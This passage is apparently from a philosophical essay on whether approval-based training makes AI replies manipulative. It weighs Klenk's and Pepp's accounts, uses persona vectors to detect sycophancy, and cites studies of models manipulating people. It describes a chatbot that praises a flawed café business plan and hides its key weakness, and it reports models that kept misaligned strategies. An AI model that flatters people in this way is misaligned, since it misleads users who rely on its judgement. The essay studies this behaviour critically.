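Birch's trip to Paris shows another limitation. If ten thousand ratings all favoured compliments, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Each rating would have a tiny influence, even though together they could largely explain the compliment. The investigator therefore has to estimate the effect of removing the whole group, and the method becomes less reliable for such a large change. Even a good estimate would identify the examples that mattered without showing whether raters liked them for the reasons they gave or for their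 flattery.

#### Reading a signal inside the model

Another kind of evidence comes from the model's internal activity while it writes. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for traits including sycophancy. To find the vector for sycophancy, researchers instruct a model to be sycophantic on some runs and to avoid sycophancy on others, record its internal activity as numbers while it replies, and average the numbers for each set of runs. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activity. An investigator can then measure how far the activity behind a new reply lies in that direction.

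A strong sycophancy signal while the model was writing the refinancing paragraph would be some evidence that it was producing flattery and not just advice that happened to be welcome. That would help show whether something like an aim was present, which the wording alone cannot show. The investigator can also weaken the signal artificially and have the model answer again. If the compliment usually disappears but the figures and the recommendation stay, the signal probably helped produce the compliment and not the advice.

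The signal does not show whether the tendency came from ratings, internet text or a homeowner's request for encouragement. Running the same prompt through the reference model would help separate these explanations. The signal could also be misleading, because a direction derived from obvious flattery may respond to any friendly tone and miss an answer that pleases by leaving out bad news.

The signal also concerns only the model that writes the text. In the twelve-draft system, that model might write every draft without any sign of sycophancy, and the separate scoring program could still pick the draft that flatters the homeowner most.

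## Whether the test condemns too much

A history of ratings may explain why a model complimented the homeowner, but a rule that counts such a history against a message could apply to almost everything that models and people say. Klenk worries that his view makes generative AI "necessarily manipulative," and this worry is serious because he rejects rival views for being too broad. He argues, for example, that manipulation can't simply be influence that bypasses conscious deliberation, because people often believe a credible source without deliberating, and testimony is unlikely to be manipulation. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk still lists an "overly broad categorisation" of generative AI among the dangers his view has to avoid.

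Klenk had once been more willing to accept the broad conclusion. In *Digital Well-Being and Online Manipulation* (2020), he suspected that software agents such as recommender systems necessarily manipulate the people who use them. Such a system may learn that users aged 25 to 30 often like travelling, and predict that a trip will excite one of them. But what a person has reason to do can differ from what they currently want. Klenk argues that a system that has learned only such correlations does not grasp reasons, so it cannot aim to reveal them.

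That argument doesn't depend on ratings, so it would apply equally to a system that nobody had trained on approval. It is also hard to reconcile with Klenk's later reading of "aim" as function. A bus timetable has the function of informing passengers, even though it can't understand anything. If a subscription page can have the function of keeping customers without understanding them, a program can presumably have the function of showing people reasons without understanding reasons.

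### Speech that approval has shaped

Past selection for effect shapes people's speech too. Suppose a statistics lecturer reads her students' ratings every term for ten years. The ratings go up when she opens with a worked example and when she skips a difficult proof, so she keeps doing both. By now the ratings have shaped her whole manner of speaking, including how she announces the exam date.

Children also learn partly from approval what to say. A toddler gets a biscuit and a smile for saying "please", and the scolding stops when they say "sorry". Children surely pick up most words just by hearing them, but if any contribution from approval is enough to make a message manipulative, then even a sincere apology thirty years later counts as manipulative.

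One theory of reasoning would extend the problem to every argument anyone gives. Mercier and Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* (2011) proposes that the function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments intended to persuade. People tend to look for arguments that support conclusions they have already reached. The paper treats this tendency as what we should expect from a capacity for arguing, although others have seen it as a flaw. If the theory is right, even a proof in geometry relies on a capacity that evolved partly because it helped people persuade one another.

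Some critics of Mercier and Sperber's theory accept that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but say that people came to use it for reflection and important decisions as well. Others question the evidence that people can tell good arguments from bad. A commentary printed just before Weber and Johnson's *Query theory* calls that evidence circular, because the researchers had no principled way to construct good and bad arguments and only pretested them. This matters because, on Mercier and Sperber's theory, listeners use reasoning to evaluate what others tell them. Selection for persuasiveness will tend to favour sound arguments if listeners evaluate them well, and whatever works if they don't. The lecturer is a problem for causal-history accounts either way, since her case does not depend on how reasoning evolved.

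Leaving ratings out of training would not avoid the taint either, because a reference model imitates human writing, much of which survived because of its effect on readers. If all such selection taints what comes after it, hardly any model or person can produce an untainted sentence. The label would then give no reason to prefer one training method or one statement over another.

### A sum and a business plan

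A woman who hopes to open a café asks a chatbot what a year's rent comes to at $2,350 a month, and it correctly answers $28,200. She then pastes in her business plan, which assumes that one in four passers-by will stop for coffee. The chatbot calls the plan outstanding and tells her she is clearly ready to open, without mentioning that assumption. Most people would criticise the second reply but not the first.

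The same approval-trained model wrote both messages. Suppose the reference model gives the correct sum 97% of the time and the trained model 98%, and that training raised the share of glowing verdicts on plans like this one from 5% to 40%. There are four main replies to the charge that causal-history accounts condemn too much, and these two messages help show what each achieves.

### Accepting the breadth

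One answer is to accept that both messages are manipulative but deny that this is alarming, since only the wrongness of manipulation comes in degrees. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk thinks lovers may manipulate each other legitimately. We also expect parents to give their children reasons more often as the children grow up. He takes this as a sign that manipulating people becomes less acceptable as they become more able to act on reasons.

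In a footnote to *Digital Well-Being and Online Manipulation*, Klenk admits that his account covers many everyday influences, but he sees only a "slight blemish" in some of them. Other things being equal, he thinks, a method that tried to show the person reasons would have been preferable. The law also tolerates a good deal of manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of promising children a reward for eating their vegetables, which is legal, and says that manipulation becomes a legal wrong only when someone can prove harm.

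This answer gives sensible results for the café owner. It is hard to think of a better way to tell her the rent than stating the sum, so that message has no flaw worth mentioning. The response to her plan would obviously have been better if it had questioned the figure for passers-by. But the difference between these judgements comes entirely from what the messages say and what they might lead her to do. Both messages share the same history of ratings, so a critic could ignore that history and reach the same judgements.

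A defender could give history some weight by grading each message's taint according to how much training favoured it. The log-probability ratio is about 0.01 for the sum and 2.08 for the verdict on the plan, so it separates these two cases. But the ratio is negative for any reply that training made less likely, and a message can't have negative taint. The ratio also doesn't distinguish flattery from a correct answer that training made much more common, so the defender would need another standard as well.

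### Counting only selection close to the message

A defender of the test could instead ignore selection that happened long before the message. Evolution shaped people long before anyone wrote a geometry proof, and an adult may apologize decades after being rewarded with a biscuit as a toddler. Ranking twelve drafts, by contrast, happens moments before the reader sees the winner.

It is harder to say why closeness should matter, since a delay, a lack of records or a shift in blame doesn't change whether a message is manipulative. The best reason is that a longer history gives other causes more chances to intervene. Between the biscuit and the apology, the speaker learned what it means to wrong somebody, and that may now be why he apologises.

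If so, closeness is a rough guide to whether the selection still explains the message, and it fails in the café owner's case. Nobody ranked either message against other drafts before it was sent. If the rule counts only selection among drafts, neither the sum nor the flattering verdict is manipulative, but if it also counts the last round of training, both are. No cutoff for closeness can separate the two messages, because the same training produced the weights behind both and is equally close to each.

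The example of the lecturer raises the same difficulty. Last term's ratings are equally close to her decision to skip the proof and to her statement that the exam is on Friday, but only skipping the proof looks like something she does to please.

### Counting only what the reward explains

On a third approach, training counts against a message only if the effect it rewarded still explains the message's content. The ratings explain the flattery well. At least 35 of every 40 people who receive a glowing verdict on a plan like this one would have received something else from the reference model. The ratings explain little about the sum, for which the corresponding figure is one in 98.

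But suppose the reference model had got the sum right only half the time, and raters had checked the figures and rewarded correct ones. If the trained model now gets it right 98% of the time, at least 48 of every 98 people who get the right answer do so because of the ratings. The rewarded effect explains the content, yet it would be wrong to call the answer manipulative. The approach therefore needs a second condition about how the content came to be rewarded.

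Pepp and her co-authors already require that the behaviour tends to bypass people's rational decision-making. A correct sum gives the café owner a fact she can check and use, whereas praise for a plan with a glaring flaw can make her confident without giving her any reason to be.

Klenk's versions of the condition give less consistent results. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, one requirement for avoiding manipulation is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. Raters who check figures would have marked down a wrong sum, so training on their ratings seems to meet the requirement. But raters who enjoy praise would have rewarded praise of a worse plan too. Klenk adds a second requirement, that whatever method the influencer chose would have revealed reasons. The model meets this if we consider only how it answers sums, but not if we consider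 everything it might say to please someone. Klenk doesn't specify which comparison is right.

Klenk is stricter in *Digital Well-Being and Online Manipulation*. He discusses Cronometer, a nutrition app that emailed customers to tell them that most people who log an activity in their first week keep using the app. Klenk grants that this gives customers a reason. But if the app gives reasons only because they work best, he thinks its aim is better described as getting the desired behaviour. In his view, a system that reveals reasons merely as a means to engagement still acts manipulatively. By that standard, the correct sum is manipulative whenever correctness was just a reliable way to please raters. Klenk's strict version therefore condemns too much, which is the problem this approach was meant to solve, while Pepp and her co-authors' version avoids it.

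Klenk's own example of an honest advertiser suggests that the strict version goes too far. A marketer puts up a poster that lists the actual benefits of a new medicine. Klenk says the marketer can avoid manipulating passers-by without caring about the goals of every one of them. But most marketers list benefits because it sells medicine, and some would list something else if that sold more. To clear the poster and still condemn Gorin's politician, Klenk has to say that the marketer chose it to inform people and that the politician did not choose her arguments for that purpose. Even if we knew everything about the ratings used to train a model, we might still not know whether it resembles the marketer or the politician.

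The approach handles the other human cases fairly well. Ratings explain why the lecturer skips the proof, and if students liked the omission only because it saved them effort, that is a fair criticism of her. Ratings do not explain why she says the exam is on Friday. The theory that reasoning evolved for argument may explain why people can construct proofs, but not why a particular proof concludes that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees.

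The test can also cover a reference model that flatters before anyone has rated its replies. Suppose the model praises business plans because it has read thousands of endorsements that people copied because they brought in customers. That selection happened among human writers, but it still helps to explain the praise. Counting this kind of selection doesn't make a correct sum manipulative, because the model could have learned the sum from arithmetic books whose answers people kept because they were right.

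### Revising what approval taught

Perhaps the important difference between people and models is that people can examine the habits they learned because others approved. The lecturer may notice that her ratings are higher when she skips the proof, decide that her students need it, and put it back. The man who learned as a toddler that saying "sorry" ends a scolding can ask himself whether he is sorry when he says it now.

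This ability depends partly on other people. If Mercier and Sperber are right that people tend to reason in support of conclusions they already hold, the lecturer who reflects alone may well find persuasive reasons for leaving the proof out. She would probably do better to ask a colleague who disagrees with her. In a later reply to commentators, Mercier and Sperber (2019) say that people are good at argumentation and consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works. They hope that critical discussion among scientists will gradually eliminate wrong theories.

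A model can do part of this. The user could ask the café chatbot to list the plan's weakest assumptions before giving a verdict, and it might well find the one about passers-by. But the second answer comes from the same weights as the first. If training on approval made the model tend to agree with people, it may criticise the plan because the user now seems to want criticism, then praise it again when she sounds disappointed. The exchange also doesn't change the model's weights, so it will have the same habit with the next person who brings a bad plan.

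None of the experiments described so far tested whether a model can use its own reflection to undo what it learned from approval. The closest evidence is discouraging, because Wei and colleagues' prosecutors kept their misaligned strategies even after relearning to spot made-up claims. Changing the reward worked better, but the researchers made that change, not the models.

Most speech is unreflective, and even for people, the ability to revise a habit does not clear a message that nobody revised. A flatterer who could have considered whether his praise was true, but did not, seems more at fault than one who lacked the ability. Reflection clears a message only when it affects what the speaker says. If the chatbot checks the rent with a calculator and would have corrected a wrong figure, the check helps explain why the café owner reads $28,200. If it reviews her plan against a list of common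 mistakes and would have withdrawn its praise on finding one, praise that survives the review no longer depends only on its power to please. Revision is therefore one way the explanation of a message can change, for both people and models.

### Every reply

The argument that every reply from an approval-trained model is tainted starts from the reply's source. When one side in a trial pays an expert witness, the jury ought to know, even if everything the witness says is true. The payment gives jurors a reason to be careful with all the testimony, because they cannot tell which parts it influenced. The café owner is in a similar position. She may be able to check the sum, but she asked the chatbot about her plan because she could not judge it herself. Liang and colleagues' simulated shop supports the analogy, because after training the assistant's "yes" became weaker evidence even when it was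 true.

A broad label may also have practical advantages. Klenk notes that calling some applications manipulative could have good consequences if it brings them under public scrutiny or regulation. This works much better if the label covers only some applications, since a regulator who also has to check a model's arithmetic has less time to check its business advice.

None of the philosophers discussed so far holds that training a model on ratings makes all its replies manipulative. Klenk's 2020 argument about software agents comes closest to this view, but it rests on the agents' inability to grasp reasons. The witness analogy does not establish the view either. A juror can distrust an expert's opinion about who caused an accident and still believe her about the date. Similarly, a good reason to be cautious about a source does not by itself show a fault in everything it produces.

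A developer that accepted the verdict would have to disclose what it rewards and justify using approval when another signal would train the model equally well. This would fit Klenk's principle that a non-manipulative method is preferable if it would be as efficient and safe. A company that deploys the chatbot would have to warn its customers about everything the chatbot writes, including recipes and sums. But people soon stop reading a warning that appears under every reply, and on Klenk's view the replies would be manipulative even with a warning.

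### No reply

On the opposite view, we should judge a speaker by what it does now. Upbringing, applause and evolution have shaped how everyone speaks, and we do not examine a person's childhood before deciding whether a remark was manipulative. We ask whether it was false, whether it applied pressure, and whether the speaker chose it for its effect on the listener. A finished model that samples a single reply does not choose it for its effect. The reply may still be false or harmful, and can be criticised for that. If the training was wrong, the fault lies in what the developer did to the model, and not necessarily in each sentence the model writes.

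None of the philosophers discussed so far defends this verdict for trained models, but a related argument appears in the debate about nudges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of nudges argue that deliberate framing is not manipulative, because it is often impossible to frame a decision without pointing people in some direction. A surgeon who tells a patient the odds has to mention either the 90% who survive or the 10% who die. Similarly, a developer cannot train a model on human language without passing on some habits that people acquired by pleasing others.

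The parallel supports only part of the conclusion. The surgeon has to choose some frame, but it doesn't have to be the one that gets more patients to agree. Similarly, a developer has to choose some reward, but can choose one that doesn't go up when a café owner hears what she hopes to hear. Unavoidable influence may be innocent, but the extra 35 glowing verdicts in every 100 were avoidable.

Companies could also exploit the verdict by moving persuasive ranking from generation into training. The verdict's defenders can reply that the developer would then be guilty of training the model that way. That would deter developers only if someone held them responsible for their choice of reward, whatever each reply looks like. Deployers would only need to check replies for falsehood and pressure and avoid ranking drafts by predicted effect, and could ignore how training shaped the model's writing.

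### Only some replies

Training, then, makes a reply manipulative when the effect it rewarded explains the reply's content and that content works by getting around the reader's judgement. By this test, the answer to the sum is not manipulative, even if ratings taught the model to get sums right, but the flattering verdict on the plan is. The same standard applies to people and models, so not every apology counts as manipulation.

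Pepp and her co-authors' account implies this verdict, although in their summary for Cardiff University they apply the account to a recommendation algorithm, not to individual chatbot replies. Klenk could also accept the verdict if he required only that raters would have marked down a reply that did not reveal reasons. But he requires revealing reasons to be more than a means to some other end, so he would have to condemn many more replies.

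The main drawback is that nobody can tell whether a message is manipulative from the training alone or the message alone. A model might praise two customers' plans equally, a bad one because the model flatters and a good one because the plan is good. To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to keep the reference model, compare it with the trained one on matched replies, and find out what raters were responding to. Asking raters to mark manipulative replies would not be enough. Klenk says that users have a questionable record of spotting manipulation and that their judgements about it sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions.

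The developer would also have to repeat the comparison for each kind of task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six frontier models on 13,590 scenarios in six environments, from negotiations to agentic workflows. They ranked the models in each environment by how often each one manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one environment barely predicted its rank in another.

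The causes also varied. Manipulation depended mainly on instructions and binding incentives when models could gain by misrepresenting what they would do in future, and mainly on the difficulty of the task when they could gain by misrepresenting a fact. With only six models to rank, any single correlation is unreliable, and Zaman and colleagues did not test whether approval training caused the behavior they measured. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that is honest about sums, or even in negotiations, will be honest about a business plan.

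Pepp and her co-authors place the duty of precaution on the companies that produce such algorithms and want them to meet it before release. Klenk adds that monitoring must continue after release, because a system can start well and go wrong later. His example is an early Microsoft chatbot that did so as it updated its behaviour in response to users.

A bank that offers the chatbot to small businesses usually cannot inspect its training, and may not want to manipulate anyone. In *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, a series of posts, Klenk warns that good intentions are not enough, because the rules by which generative AI influences people may differ from the rules we think good influence should follow. The bank can still ask the developer what it rewarded in training. It can also give the chatbot a hundred business plans with known flaws, each written once by a hopeful owner and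 once by a neutral analyst, and compare how often the chatbot fails to mention the flaw in each version.
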